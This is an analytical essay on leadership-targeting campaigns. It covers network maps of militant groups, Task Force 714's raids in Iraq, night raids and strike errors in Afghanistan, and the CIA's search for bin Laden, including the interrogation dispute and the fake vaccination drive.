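All of these scores depend on the map of the network. Besides the gaps in Krebs's map of the September 11 hijackers, *Modeling Terrorist Networks* (Fellman and Wright, 2003) lists two problems that Krebs met: the analyst has to decide whom to count as part of the group, and the network keeps changing while the analyst draws it.

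Krebs's map also shows how much a ranking can depend on a few links. On the full map, Atta ranks first in degree, betweenness and closeness, which measures how few steps a person needs to reach everyone else. Without the thinnest links, many of them phone calls from just before the attacks, another hijacker, Nawaf Alhazmi, overtakes him in betweenness and closeness. A journalist whom Fellman and Wright quote suggests that Alhazmi may have played a large part in the planning and that Atta became more prominent when it was time to act. That could explain the change, but the ranking may simply be unstable. This network was also unusually easy to map, because the attack was over and the names of the nineteen hijackers were known.

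Gaps in the army's map do more harm because they are not random. In the nine-person group, an army that has never heard of B or H still finds F at the top of its betweenness list. But F is the person it is most likely to miss, because he knows how much depends on him and so carries no phone and visits after dark. Without F, the map shows two unconnected cells. A now has a betweenness of 4 and everybody else has zero, so A ranks first on both scores. The army captures A, and the real network stays connected.

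Similar gaps appear in real data. Lambiotte (2025) notes that surveillance of large criminal groups such as the Sicilian Mafia often misses critical communications. In the PKK's photographs, leaders pose with many recruits, while some lower-ranking officers on Turkey's wanted lists seem to appear disproportionately rarely. The targeting cycle probably adds another bias. Prisoners describe the people they knew, so analysts know most about cells that the army has already damaged.

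A map can also include people who aren't members of the group. A shopkeeper who sells phones to every cell may have a higher betweenness than any commander, whether or not he knows who his customers are. His score is a reason to investigate him, but it isn't proof that he is a member, let alone that an army would be justified in killing him.

### Specialists or leaders

People like F are part of the case for targeting middle-level members. In the simulations reported in *Criminal network vulnerabilities and adaptations* (2017), removing members with high betweenness disrupted criminal networks in the fewest steps. Removing those with the most links, or those who held the money or the chemicals for making drugs, took more steps.

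Skill provides a separate argument, because a group can make a new introduction in a day but cannot train a bomb-maker in one. If the holder of a post lasts L months on average before the army catches him, and the group needs T months to replace him, somebody fills the post for a fraction L/(L + T) of the time. Suppose L is six months. A driver whom the group can replace in a week leaves his post empty only 4 per cent of the time. If a bomb-maker takes six months to replace, his post is empty half the time, and if the army doubles its tempo so that L falls to three months, two-thirds of the time. A top leader whose group replaces him in a week, as Zarqawi's did, is in the driver's position by this measure. (The formula ignores whether the new man is any good, which is a large part of the question of succession.)

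The Dutch cannabis network is a reason not to rely too much on this argument. Some of its specialists, such as the people who tampered with the electricity supply, were hard to replace, but the strategies that chose people for their skills failed along with the rest. Removing specialists can work only if replacements are scarce and the hunters keep catching them.

Supporters of targeting top leaders can reply that a line on a network map doesn't show who gives the orders. Van Elteren and his co-authors acknowledge that their simulation treats every relationship as equal and two-way, although real leaders direct their subordinates. A method that leaves out authority will undervalue people who contribute mainly authority, and Jemaah Islamiyah shows how much that can matter. Supporters can also cite the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which credits its "kingpin strategy" of going after senior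 members with a major part in the collapse of Pablo Escobar's Medellín cartel, according to *Growth and Containment of a Hierarchical Criminal Network* (2015). In that paper's own simulation, the best time to arrest a kingpin is while his network is still small. But the simulation assumes that capturing him is the goal, so it doesn't test whether he is the right target.

Mexico has used the same strategy with less success. *Beyond Kingpins* estimates that the number of identifiable criminal groups there rose from about 98 in 2010 to about 198 in 2019. Such counts depend on how a group is defined, and removing leaders was surely not the only cause of the rise. Still, a network that breaks up may become several working organisations, and no measure of connectivity would show this.

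Fellman (2009), in *Understanding the Complexity of Terrorist Networks*, doubts both approaches. He thinks "soft targets" at the middle and lower levels are mostly not worth pursuing, and he would rather isolate cells or feed their leaders false information than remove anyone. Much of his evidence comes from a simulation of how organisations choose policies, which has little in common with a raid on a forger. But he is right that pursuing a minor figure takes up aircraft and analysts that could be used to find someone else.

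Middle-level members seem to be better targets than the top leader when several people could lead the group but few can do a particular job, while the leader seems to be the better target when his subordinates cannot act without him. To tell which kind of group it faces, an army needs to know how orders travel and how long it takes to replace people, and a map of who knows whom rarely shows either.

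## What the raids achieved in Iraq and Afghanistan

The United States carried out its largest manhunts in Iraq and Afghanistan. By 2010, Task Force 714 and the forces working alongside it had reduced al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq to a remnant, but four years later that remnant captured Iraq's second-largest city. The Taliban won the war in Afghanistan even though American and allied forces had killed or captured its commanders for almost twenty years.

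### Al-Qaeda in Iraq from 2006 to 2010

In late 2006 the American military was close to giving up Anbar, the big Sunni province west of Baghdad, to al-Qaeda in Iraq, Craig Whiteside recalls in *Book Review Roundtable* (Tankel, Whiteside and colleagues, 2021). The group had lost Zarqawi that June, and Abu Ayyub al-Masri had taken over. Later that year the group and its allies formed the Islamic State of Iraq under Abu Omar al-Baghdadi, a little-known Iraqi administrator. Whiteside thinks Zarqawi's death helped the group, because an obscure local man replaced a controversial foreigner and the loose alliance gained a proper structure. This is hard to prove, since the group might have made the same changes with Zarqawi alive. But violence in Iraq kept rising for about a year after he died.

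Shultz gives the Pentagon's weekly counts of attacks and other serious incidents, which can be set beside the task force's raids.

| Period | Violent incidents a week, all groups | Task force raids |
|---|---|---|
| August 2004 | About 600 | 18 in the month |
| August and September 2006 | More than 1,400 by September | 300 in August |
| Summer 2007 | Nearly 1,800 at the peak | About 300 a month |
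| End of 2009 | Fewer than 200 | Two or three a night |

Violence in Iraq fell by almost 90 per cent in two and a half years. American deaths fell from 904 in 2007 to 149 in 2009 and 60 in 2010. Civilian deaths fell from more than 1,700 in May 2007 to an average of about 200 a month between mid-2008 and mid-2011, according to Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro in *Testing the Surge* (2012).

These totals include attacks by Shia militias and other Sunni insurgents, so they are a poor measure of al-Qaeda in Iraq. Whiteside's collection of the group's own statements is a better one. It holds 1,104 from 2006 and 932 from 2007, a fall of 16 per cent in a year when the task force carried out about 3,600 raids. One statement can claim several attacks, and a group in trouble may boast more, so attacks may have fallen further than statements did. Still, the statements show no sign of a collapse in 2007.

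By early 2010 the group was much smaller, and the Americans knew more about it. General Ray Odierno, the top American commander in Iraq, said that his forces and the Iraqis had got inside its apparent headquarters in Mosul, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. The operations that began there led American and Iraqi forces to Masri and Abu Omar. They killed both men in a joint operation in the Tikrit area, and the group confirmed the deaths in April, according to UPI (2010). In June Odierno announced that the two armies had captured or killed 34 of the group's top 42 leaders in about 90 days. He also said the group had lost its connection with al-Qaeda's senior leadership in Pakistan and Afghanistan, Long War Journal (2010) reported.

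The figure of 34 out of 42, or 81 per cent, depends on whom the American command chose to count as a top leader, and every promotion adds a new name to such a list. Shultz gives only 26 leaders killed or captured in the whole of 2010, presumably because he or his source used a narrower definition. According to MPR News' *US general* (2010), Odierno expected the group to remain a problem for years and said the next job was to stop middle- and low-ranking fighters from filling the empty places. He called what remained the "irreducible minimum", meaning a group too weak to threaten the state but still able to carry out an occasional attack.

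### Troops, defectors and raids

The raids were one of several changes in Iraq at about the same time. Starting in Anbar in the autumn of 2006, Sunni tribes and insurgents who had fought beside al-Qaeda in Iraq turned against it, in a movement called the Awakening. The United States paid these men, the Sons of Iraq, about $300 a month each, and by the end of 2007 there were roughly 100,000 of them. President Bush announced the surge in January 2007 and sent about 30,000 more soldiers. General David Petraeus moved American troops out of their large bases into small posts, from which they patrolled on foot and protected civilians.

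Biddle and colleagues examined whether the Awakening or the surge alone could have reduced the violence. They used military records of 193,264 violent incidents and interviews with seventy officers who had served in the campaign.

Biddle and his co-authors base their case that the Awakening needed the surge on four earlier attempts by Sunni tribes to change sides, all of which failed. The most similar was the Anbar People's Council, which seventeen tribal elders organised in late 2005. Al-Qaeda in Iraq bombed a police recruitment drive in January 2006, killing seventy people. By the end of the month, its own campaign of leadership decapitation had killed almost half of the founding elders, and the council disbanded. In 2007 insurgents killed Sheikh Sattar, the Awakening's original leader, with a roadside bomb, but the movement survived. Biddle and his co-authors think it survived because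 American soldiers were now close enough to protect the people who had changed sides.

To find out whether the surge needed the Awakening to reduce violence, "Testing the Surge" examined 38 areas where the date the Sons of Iraq first appeared was known. It expressed each month's incidents as a percentage of that area's worst month, then fitted one straight line to the three months before the Sons of Iraq appeared and another to the three months after. Violence was falling by an average of 2.5 percentage points a month before they appeared and 5.8 points a month after. The trend improved in 24 of the 38 areas. In 19 areas, violence was still rising when the Sons of Iraq appeared, and it then began to fall in all 19. The paper calculates that at the slower pace, violence would still have been at its mid-2006 level when the last surge brigade left in July 2008.

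Evidence from only three areas clearly supported the view that the surge was enough. Some other areas grew calmer without defectors, but this required more troops than the United States could have sent everywhere. Parts of Diyala province needed an operation with about 25,000 American troops and 50,000 Iraqis.

Hagan, Kaiser and colleagues, in *Assessing the Synergy Thesis in Iraq*, object that all 38 areas had Sons of Iraq, so there were none without them to compare against. They also point out that in eight of the 24 areas counted as supporting the theory, violence was already falling before the Sons of Iraq arrived. Without those eight, the share that fits the theory drops to 42 per cent. They give more credit to the ceasefire that Muqtada al-Sadr, the leader of the largest Shia militia, declared at the end of August 2007. Civilian deaths across Iraq fell from 2,390 in August to 1,287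 in September.

The missing comparison is a weakness, and a straight line is a crude summary of three uneven months. The eight areas are less damaging than they look, because Biddle and his co-authors predict a faster fall in violence after the Sons of Iraq appear, which doesn't require violence to have been rising beforehand. The ceasefire came too late to explain the start of the decline, since total incidents began to fall in May, but it probably explains much of what happened in the autumn. Biddle and his co-authors argue, though, that Sadr stopped fighting partly because the Sunni threat had receded and American troops were free to turn on his militia.

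*Revisiting the 2007 Surge in Iraq*, by Minkov and Tikuisis, offers a third view, that violence had generally peaked before the surge. This is consistent with the pattern in Anbar, where weekly incidents fell from 450 in the first week of January 2007 to roughly 150 four months later, but hard to reconcile with the national totals, which peaked that summer.

None of this tests whether the raids reduced violence. Biddle and his co-authors mention in a footnote that some observers, including the journalist Bob Woodward, thought leadership targeting had brought the insurgency close to defeat by late 2007, but they don't examine the idea. The best argument against it is the timing. The task force reached 300 raids a month in August 2006, but violence kept rising for most of a year. It then fell while the task force continued raiding at roughly the same rate. If the raids alone had been enough,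 violence should have fallen sooner.

The task force's commanders told Shultz that the raids' effect built up slowly and that they could see it before it appeared in the statistics. By the end of 2006, leaders of the raiding teams were reporting that al-Qaeda in Iraq was "cracking". Prisoners said the group could no longer control territory as it once had, and its members later described similar troubles in intercepted messages. Such messages are good evidence when the group doesn't know anyone is reading them, but outsiders have to rely on the commanders' account of what these contained. The commanders were also judging their own campaign, several years afterwards.

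Raids at a steady pace can have very different effects when a group's recruitment changes. In an earlier example, a force removed 200 members a month from a group that recruited 250, so the group grew by 50. Suppose the Awakening cuts recruitment to 100. The same raids now shrink the group by 100 a month, and without them it would still grow by 100. In this example, neither the raids nor the Awakening could shrink the group alone, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the decline each one caused.

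The raids and the defections were probably more closely connected than this arithmetic suggests, because the defectors also improved the raids. They knew their former comrades' names, safe houses and bomb workshops, which is the information required for the find stage of the targeting cycle. The raids may also have helped the defectors. Task Force 714 was much busier when the Awakening began in late 2006 than it had been in January, when the Anbar People's Council collapsed, so some of the assassins who would have killed Sheikh Sattar's allies may already have been dead or in prison. Biddle and his co-authors credit nearby American troops with protecting the defectors, but their evidence can't separate that protection from the effect of the raids. Comparing the number of raids in each district with their incident data would be a much better test than anything either side has offered so far.

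The raids seem to have seriously damaged al-Qaeda in Iraq, but they probably could not have produced the fall in violence by themselves. Shultz, who credits the task force more than Biddle and his co-authors do, also lists the surge, the new methods and the Awakening among the causes of that fall. McChrystal told him that the group could re-emerge unless Iraqis dealt with the political causes of the war.

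### The recovery of the Islamic State

The group that survived 2010 was small and had lost 34 of 42 leaders, but it still had what it needed to rebuild. Its governing council chose a new leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Haji Bakr, a former officer in Saddam Hussein's army, became operations chief, and the group appointed a new war minister. It also kept some competent commanders and a few working networks. Since it could still fill its top posts, it clearly had capable people beyond those on a list of its leaders.

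Al-Qaeda in Iraq found recruits among the Sons of Iraq, the men who had done most to defeat it. Shultz reports that the Iraqi government had promised them jobs in the security services, but fewer than 10,000 of more than 90,000 got one. The prime minister, Nuri al-Maliki, a Shia, distrusted armed Sunnis and moved against them. By October 2010, according to officials at the time, hundreds of the Sons of Iraq had apparently joined the insurgents, and others may have been helping secretly while still drawing government pay. Men from the Awakening had helped the task force understand al-Qaeda in Iraq, and some of them could now tell al-Qaeda in detail how the Americans worked.

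Maliki also replaced Sunni officers he suspected of disloyalty with loyal Shia. He increasingly used the Iraqi special operations units, the task force's partners, against his political opponents, and joint operations suffered. The task force left its base at Balad during 2011, and the last American troops withdrew that December.

American generals wanted to keep 20,000 to 24,000 troops in Iraq. The White House set a ceiling of 10,000, and the proposed number had fallen to 1,600 by August 2011. The Obama administration also insisted that Iraq's parliament give the troops legal immunity. Maliki wouldn't take that political risk for so small a force.

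By 2012 the group was largely free of the raids that had removed its members and the Awakening that had kept recruits away. The civil war in neighbouring Syria gave it a second country in which to fight and recruit. It also regained captured members in July 2013, when it attacked Abu Ghraib prison and freed several hundred inmates. Capture, unlike killing, removes a militant only for as long as the government holds the prison. In June 2014 the group took Mosul. According to Shultz, it routed 30,000 soldiers and 30,000 federal police in six days of fighting. Baghdadi then declared himself caliph, the ruler of all Muslims.

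Some Americans blame the withdrawal, including General Jack Keane, who says Bush won the war and Obama lost the peace. Obama's defenders answer that there had been no victory to lose, only a chance that Iraq's leaders wasted. Shultz thinks each side is partly right, and that the Americans should have stayed to help Iraq's communities agree on how to share power.

The dates weaken the simplest version of Keane's argument. Maliki began purging Sunni officers in 2009, and former Sons of Iraq were joining the insurgents in 2010. American troops prevented neither, though around 50,000 were still in the country in 2010. A force of 10,000 would have had less influence over Maliki, but it might have kept up enough raids to stop the group from growing into an army, although the task force had already handed many of its missions to the Iraqis by 2010. A smaller American force could plausibly have delayed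 the group's recovery, but it seems less likely that it would have changed the politics that contributed to it.

### Night raids in Afghanistan

McChrystal took command of the war in Afghanistan in June 2009, and Petraeus replaced him a year later. Both men had seen the targeting cycle work in Iraq. Special operations forces greatly increased their night raids on Taliban commanders, bomb-makers and suspected helpers, and by 2011 they carried out hundreds a month. The targets came from the Joint Prioritized Effects List, a classified list of people to kill or capture. Many Afghans hated having foreign soldiers in their homes at night, and President Hamid Karzai repeatedly demanded an end to the raids. In April 2012 the Americans agreed to give Afghan authorities control over them.

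The raids removed many commanders, but the Taliban generally replaced them. Coalition officers noticed that the replacements were often younger and found this encouraging, because making commanders younger had been one of Task Force 714's aims in Iraq. Critics worried that younger commanders would be more brutal and less willing to negotiate. Both may have been right, but a commander's age is a weak measure of success if he still controls the district.

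The formula for empty posts in the last section suggests why a high tempo of raids might achieve so little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a district commander lasts six months and the Taliban need two weeks to replace him. His post is empty about 8 per cent of the time. If the coalition doubles its tempo, so that he lasts three months, the post is still empty only 14 per cent of the time. The formula doesn't account for the possibility that raids might wear down the group's skill or make commanders too frightened to meet their men.

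Air strikes on named people killed many others. Leaked documents published in The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush* describe Operation Haymaker, a campaign against the Taliban and al-Qaeda in north-eastern Afghanistan. Between January 2012 and February 2013, its air strikes killed at most 35 of its intended targets, while the military recorded more than 200 other people as enemies killed in action. Over one five-month period, nearly nine out of ten of the people killed were not the intended targets. Some were surely fighters travelling with a commander, but it is impossible to say how many because the military commonly labelled the dead as enemies until someone proved otherwise, according to the source who leaked the documents.

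The raids continued after most foreign troops had left, often with Afghans doing the fighting. The CIA trained and oversaw Afghan strike forces called the Zero Units, and expanded their operations from 2017. Human Rights Watch's *The US Must Address the National Guard Shooting Suspect's CIA Training* (2026) attributes many of their attacks on civilians to mistaken identity and poor intelligence. The Intercept (2020) found at least ten previously undocumented night raids by men believed to belong to one of these units, 01. Akhtar Mohammad Tahiri, the head of Wardak's provincial council, accused the Americans of "conducting themselves as terrorists". His accusation is more telling than the same words from a Taliban spokesman because he was a senior figure on the government's side.

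### The Takhar strike

On 2 September 2010 American aircraft attacked a convoy of election campaigners in Takhar province, northern Afghanistan. The coalition announced that it had killed Muhammad Amin, the province's deputy governor in the Taliban's secret "shadow" government. It also alleged that he belonged to the Islamic Movement of Uzbekistan, a jihadist group. Clark (2011) concluded in *The Takhar attack*, a report for the Afghanistan Analysts Network, that the strike had instead killed Zabet Amanullah, a former Taliban commander who had laid down his arms in 2001.

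The military said that Amin and Amanullah were the same person. Clark interviewed survivors, witnesses, police, senior Afghan officials, and senior officers from the special forces unit that carried out the attack. Michael Semple, a researcher on the Taliban, found Amin alive in Pakistan and interviewed him there in 2011. The military still maintained that it had killed the right man. Clark's account, that they were two different men, is far better supported. The military could be right only if everyone who knew Amanullah as a separate person was wrong or lying, and the man in Pakistan was an impostor.

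Clark traces the mistake to how American intelligence studied the Taliban, which was mostly through telephone use, with almost no help from informers on the ground. Analysts have to decide who is using each phone, and they can monitor it for a long time without discovering that they were wrong. If they put Amin's name on another man's phone, every call to a known insurgent looks like more evidence against Amin, and they could collect many such calls without checking the name. Former and current Taliban in Afghanistan often know each other, so innocent calls between them are not unusual. A neighbour could easily have told the Americans that Amanullah was a real person and was out campaigning.

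More raids lead to more of these errors, even if analysts are careful. If they identify the right man 95 per cent of the time and the force carries out 300 raids a month, about fifteen of those raids will go after the wrong man. A raiding party has a chance to discover its mistake when it gets to the house, but an aircraft crew usually doesn't.

Clark also asks whether American forces treated people as combatants merely because they were close to somebody on the list, when the law presumes they are civilians. A second question is whether the military had quietly made it harder for a target to count as *hors de combat*, the legal term for someone soldiers may no longer attack because they are wounded or surrendering.

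One strike cannot show how often such errors happened. But the unit and its superiors had many reasons to correct this one, and the evidence that they were wrong was unusually strong. If they could not recognise a mistake in those conditions, official counts of commanders killed probably include other people who, like Amanullah, were mistaken for commanders.

### Mansour and the Taliban victory

Most of the Taliban's senior leaders lived in Pakistan. American soldiers could not raid them there, and most American drone strikes in Pakistan hit a different region. A commander could fight in Afghanistan, then rest and plan in Pakistan, beyond the reach of the raids. Amin's presence in Pakistan is a small example of this advantage.

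In May 2016 a US drone killed the Taliban's leader, Akhtar Mansour, as he travelled by car through Balochistan, in south-western Pakistan. President Obama said that Mansour had rejected peace talks, so it was reasonable to hope that a successor would be more flexible. Within days the Taliban chose Haibatullah Akhundzada, a religious scholar, who kept the movement together and continued the war. By the time the United States signed an agreement with the Taliban in February 2020, it was mainly negotiating its own withdrawal.

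The Taliban had already shown that they depended little on a leader's daily orders. Their founder, Mullah Omar, died in 2013, and his deputies, including Mansour, kept his death secret for more than two years while the fighting continued. Killing his successor was therefore unlikely to weaken the movement much.

The Taliban also hunted leaders, and their opponents may have found it harder to replace the ones they lost. In October 2018 a gunman killed General Abdul Raziq, the police chief of Kandahar, whom the United States had strongly supported despite allegations of torture and unlawful killings. The Cipher Brief's *The Taliban's Devastating Attack in Kandahar* says he was probably at the very top of the Taliban's list. New Lines Magazine's *The Drone Unit That Helped the Taliban Win the War* describes how a Taliban drone unit targeted Piram Qul, a militia leader who dominated Takhar. Both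 men held power through personal followings, which no official could simply hand to a successor. Killing a leader does the most damage where power depends on such a following, though these killings were not the main reason the government fell.

American troops began their final withdrawal in the spring of 2021. The Taliban took one provincial capital after another that summer, often with little fighting, and entered Kabul on 15 August.

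### Two wars compared

The largest difference between the wars was in local allies. In Iraq, organised groups of insurgents changed sides, so the Americans gained the fighters the enemy lost. The Afghan programmes that tried to copy this mostly armed villagers to defend themselves. Biddle and colleagues warned in 2012 that these villagers would face an enemy at full strength with little training, and that nobody should expect results like those of 2007 without a similar mass defection. They were right, although they had not ruled out a slower and more expensive success.

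Defectors also improved intelligence. An Iraqi who had shared a safe house with al-Qaeda in Iraq could identify its members by sight. In the Takhar strike, the Americans relied on telephones to identify their target and got the wrong man. Afghan forces had plenty of informers, but some of them used the Americans to settle private feuds, which also led to raids on the wrong houses.

Sanctuary mattered in both countries. Al-Qaeda in Iraq had some support across the Syrian border before 2010, but most of its leaders had to live within reach of the raids, which is how it lost 34 of them in three months. It grew fastest once it could also operate in Syria. The Taliban's leadership had a refuge from the start. This probably explains much of the difference in how the two groups withstood raids, but not all of it, because the Taliban also kept replacing its commanders inside Afghanistan, who had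 no such protection.

The raids were also supposed to give the Iraqi and Afghan governments time to become able to manage without American help, but capturing commanders could not make either government more trustworthy. AFP (2010) reported that the Iraqi government by then approved every counterterrorism target and that Iraqi troops accompanied the Americans on all their operations. This gave the campaign more legitimacy, but it also gave control of the system to a prime minister who used it against his rivals. The Afghan government was corrupt and depended on foreign money and air power, and night raids made it look unable to protect people in their own homes.

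The outcome is less clear when judged by the original American aim in Afghanistan, which was to destroy al-Qaeda. The United States came to fight the Taliban largely because they had sheltered the group. In 2022 al-Qaeda's leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, was found in Kabul, reportedly in a compound linked to the Taliban's interior minister. Yet *Al-Qaeda, the Taliban, and the Future of U.S. Counterterrorism in Afghanistan* (Mir, 2022) found that al-Qaeda's visible presence in the country was still limited a year after the Taliban's return, and that it had not expanded quickly or attacked the United States from there. Two decades of losses may be part of the reason. The Taliban may also have been restraining the group, and al-Qaeda would be expected to have little visible presence after spending those decades learning to hide.

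## The search for Osama bin Laden

Task Force 714 could raid every night in Iraq because it had so many targets. When one man vanished, the teams went after another. The search for Osama bin Laden had only one target. He knew the United States was looking for him, and for years he stayed off the telephone and the internet and hardly left his house.

### The escape from Tora Bora

After the Taliban lost Kabul in November 2001, bin Laden retreated to Tora Bora, an area of caves and steep valleys in eastern Afghanistan, close to Pakistan. American aircraft bombed it heavily, but Afghan militias did most of the fighting on the ground, alongside fewer than 100 American commandos. Pakistan's Frontier Corps was supposed to block the way out. Around 16 December, two days after writing his will, bin Laden walked out of Tora Bora with his bodyguards, according to *Tora Bora Revisited* (2009), a report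 by the majority staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.

Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, and General Tommy Franks, who commanded the war, had decided against sending more American troops. According to EBSCO's *Battle of Tora Bora (2001)*, Franks insisted in his memoirs that nobody had definitive evidence of bin Laden's presence, and that a large American assault would have contradicted the plan to leave the fighting to Afghans. The Senate staff cite strong evidence that bin Laden was at Tora Bora, from American officers who were there, al-Qaeda prisoners and the official history of US Special Operations Command. Whether more troops would have caught him is less certain, because they would have had to reach high ground in winter and watch a great many paths, but the force that was there had very little chance.

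### Years without a trail

The Senate staff wrote in November 2009 that most analysts believed bin Laden was still in Pakistan's tribal areas, along the Afghan border. By then he had been living for four years in Abbottabad, a town north of Islamabad that is home to Pakistan's main military academy.

Most of what outsiders know about bin Laden's movements comes from the women of his household, whom a Pakistani commission of inquiry interviewed after his death. He reached Pakistan in 2002 and lived for a time in the Swat valley. A policeman once stopped his car there for speeding, but the man travelling with him quickly settled the matter. After Pakistan arrested Khalid Sheikh Mohammed in March 2003, bin Laden moved to the town of Haripur, and in August 2005 to Abbottabad.

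The CIA had no starting point for the targeting cycle. It received many reported sightings, and bin Laden regularly issued recordings, but each tape passed through several people before it reached a broadcaster, and nobody managed to trace one back to him. In late 2005 the agency closed the unit that specialised in finding him and moved its staff to other counterterrorism work.

At about the same time, a CIA analyst set out four ways of reaching bin Laden: through his couriers, his family, his contacts with al-Qaeda's other leaders, and his messages to the media. The journalist Peter Bergen describes her paper in *Manhunt* (2012). Couriers were the most promising. Bin Laden refused to use the telephone, so somebody had to travel to carry his letters. His contacts with other leaders and the media also depended on couriers, and some of his family were in Iranian custody.

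The CIA came to focus on a man known as Abu Ahmed al-Kuwaiti, "the father of Ahmed, from Kuwait". This was an alias, and the CIA did not learn until about 2007 that he was Ibrahim Saeed Ahmed, from a Pakistani family in Kuwait. He was still hard to find, because he and his brother reportedly switched on their phones only after driving a long way from home. In 2010 the Americans intercepted one of his calls, and in August of that year Pakistanis working for the CIA followed his car from Peshawar to a house in Abbottabad.

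Al-Kuwaiti was as hard to find as F, the courier in the nine-person network, but the CIA had no reason to remove him. Like Zarqawi's spiritual adviser, he was far more useful to the CIA free, because arresting him would probably have warned bin Laden.

### The dispute over the courier

Some of the prisoners who talked about al-Kuwaiti had been held in secret CIA prisons, and the CIA had used what it called enhanced interrogation techniques on them. These included waterboarding, which makes a prisoner feel that he is drowning. After bin Laden's death, defenders of the programme credited it with finding the courier.

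The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) concluded that most of the accurate intelligence on bin Laden's courier, Abu Ahmed al-Kuwaiti, came from outside the programme. In 2002 the CIA already had information about al-Kuwaiti's family that it later described as pivotal. Prisoners held by foreign governments and the American military had also described his age, appearance and relatives.

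The most important prisoner was Hassan Ghul, an al-Qaeda operative whom Kurdish forces captured in Iraq in January 2004. The Commercial Dispatch reports both versions of what he disclosed. Before the CIA used harsh techniques on him, Ghul guessed that bin Laden lived with only one or two guards and that al-Kuwaiti probably handled all bin Laden's needs, including outgoing messages. The committee's investigators considered this the most detailed and accurate account that any CIA prisoner gave of al-Kuwaiti's links to bin Laden. Another prisoner, Ammar al-Baluchi, named al-Kuwaiti as a courier under harsh treatment, then withdrew the statement and kept changing his story.

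The CIA responded in *Information on the Courier that Led to the UBL Operation* (2014; "UBL" is its abbreviation for bin Laden). It maintained that its early files on al-Kuwaiti were much less valuable than the committee claimed, because they did not distinguish him from bin Laden's many other associates. In the agency's view, information from prisoners made him stand out. Ghul, for example, revealed after the harsh treatment that al-Kuwaiti had passed on a letter from bin Laden in late 2003, a specific event rather than a guess. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed and another senior prisoner played down al-Kuwaiti's importance, and CIA analysts took their evasions as a sign that he mattered. The agency conceded that nobody can know whether it would have got the same information without the harsh techniques.

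The two sides are partly answering different questions. The CIA has a good case that prisoners in its custody helped, because a phone number and a family description are of little use until somebody has a reason to pick them out of thousands of others. But that does not show that the harsh treatment helped. Ghul gave his most useful account before it began, and he might have mentioned the letter anyway if the interrogators had kept talking to him, as McChrystal's interrogators did for weeks with the prisoner who led them towards Zarqawi. The lies are even weaker evidence for the programme, because the analysts could recognise them only by comparing them with true statements other people had already made.

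Neither side was neutral. The CIA was defending its own conduct, and the committee's Democratic staff wrote the study from documents, without interviewing the officers involved. But the order of Ghul's statements is documented, and it supports the committee's position on harsh treatment.

### The house in Abbottabad

The house was much larger than its neighbours and had walls up to 18 feet high. It had no telephone or internet connection, and the residents burned their rubbish instead of putting it out for collection. Al-Kuwaiti and his brother lived there with their families. A third family almost never went out. Its size and composition matched what the CIA knew of bin Laden's family. A tall man sometimes walked in circles in the yard, but the analysts could not measure his height from above precisely enough to identify him.

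All of this was consistent with bin Laden living there, but also with a different militant leader living there, or with al-Kuwaiti having found a new employer who valued his privacy. The analysts mostly agreed on the facts but not on how likely these other explanations were. According to Bergen and the journalist Mark Bowden, some of the analysts closest to the case put the chance that it was bin Laden at about 95 per cent. Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, put it at 60 per cent. He had been at the agency when it wrongly judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and he thought the circumstantial evidence for that had been stronger. A separate team assigned to look for other explanations went as low as 40 per cent.

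President Obama told his advisers that whether bin Laden was in the compound was essentially a coin toss. Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser criticise this in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2015), because disagreement among experts is not itself a reason to settle on 50 per cent. The analysts' estimates of 95, 60 and 40 per cent average 65 per cent. If the analysts had used separate evidence, the right answer might have been higher than the average, because each source would have added something. They were mostly looking at the same evidence, so the average is a sensible start.

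The disagreement may not have mattered much for the decision. Let B be the benefit of a raid that finds bin Laden, and C the harm from one that finds somebody else, each compared with doing nothing. A raid is worthwhile if the probability p that he is there satisfies

p > C / (B + C)

If the benefit of success is three times the harm of failure, the threshold is 25 per cent, and even the lowest estimate supports a raid. If the two are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent, and the lowest estimate weighs against a raid. The formula leaves out the chance that a raid goes wrong even at the right house, and the option of waiting for better evidence. Waiting was also risky, because more people learned the secret every week and any leak could have prompted bin Laden to flee.

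Obama's advisers also considered bombing the house. Bombs large enough to be sure of killing everyone inside would have killed the women and children, and might have left no proof of who had died. A raid would show whether bin Laden was there and let the Americans search the house, but it meant sending soldiers deep into Pakistan without its government's consent.

William McRaven, McChrystal's former deputy, commanded the operation. Early on 2 May 2011, 23 Navy SEALs flew from Afghanistan with an interpreter and a dog. One of their two helicopters came down hard inside the compound, but nobody aboard was seriously hurt. The SEALs killed al-Kuwaiti, his brother, his brother's wife and bin Laden's son Khalid, and then bin Laden on the top floor. They left after about forty minutes with his body, his computers and many storage devices. McRaven's units did similar raids nightly in Afghanistan,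 but the find and fix stages for this one had taken more than nine years.

### The sham vaccination drive

Before the raid, the CIA tried to use DNA to check its analysts' guess that bin Laden was living in the Abbottabad house. It recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination drive in the town, hoping to get DNA from children in the house and compare it with samples from bin Laden's relatives. As far as is publicly known, the drive never produced the DNA. Newspapers revealed the ruse in July 2011. The Pakistani Taliban had been attacking vaccination as a Western plot for years, and the ruse gave them a real example to cite.

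Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2022), in *In Vaccines We Trust*, estimated what this did to vaccination in Pakistan. They used a large household survey and compared children born before and after the disclosure. A simple before-and-after comparison would also pick up floods, shortages and anything else that changed in 2011, so they compared districts as well. The Cato Institute published their summary of the reasoning: parents in districts with more support for Islamist parties should be more likely to believe the Taliban's message. The method, called difference-in-differences, calculates

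effect = (change in districts with strong Islamist support) − (change in districts with weak support)

Researchers found that vaccination rates fell by 23 to 39 per cent in districts with stronger Islamist support, relative to those with weaker support. SciTechDaily reported that girls' rates fell more than boys'.

These figures compare the fall in vaccination between two kinds of district, so they do not mean that vaccination across Pakistan fell by a quarter or more. Suppose coverage starts at 60 per cent everywhere, then drops to 45 in the Islamist districts and 55 in the others. The estimate is the difference between the two drops, 10 points, or about 17 per cent of the starting level. It is too low if the news also caused the 5-point drop that both kinds of district shared. It is too high if something else, such as Taliban threats against vaccinators that would have come anyway, hit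 the Islamist districts harder after July 2011. Comparing districts cannot completely rule this out, but the drop is large, and both its timing and its location fit the explanation that the news caused it.

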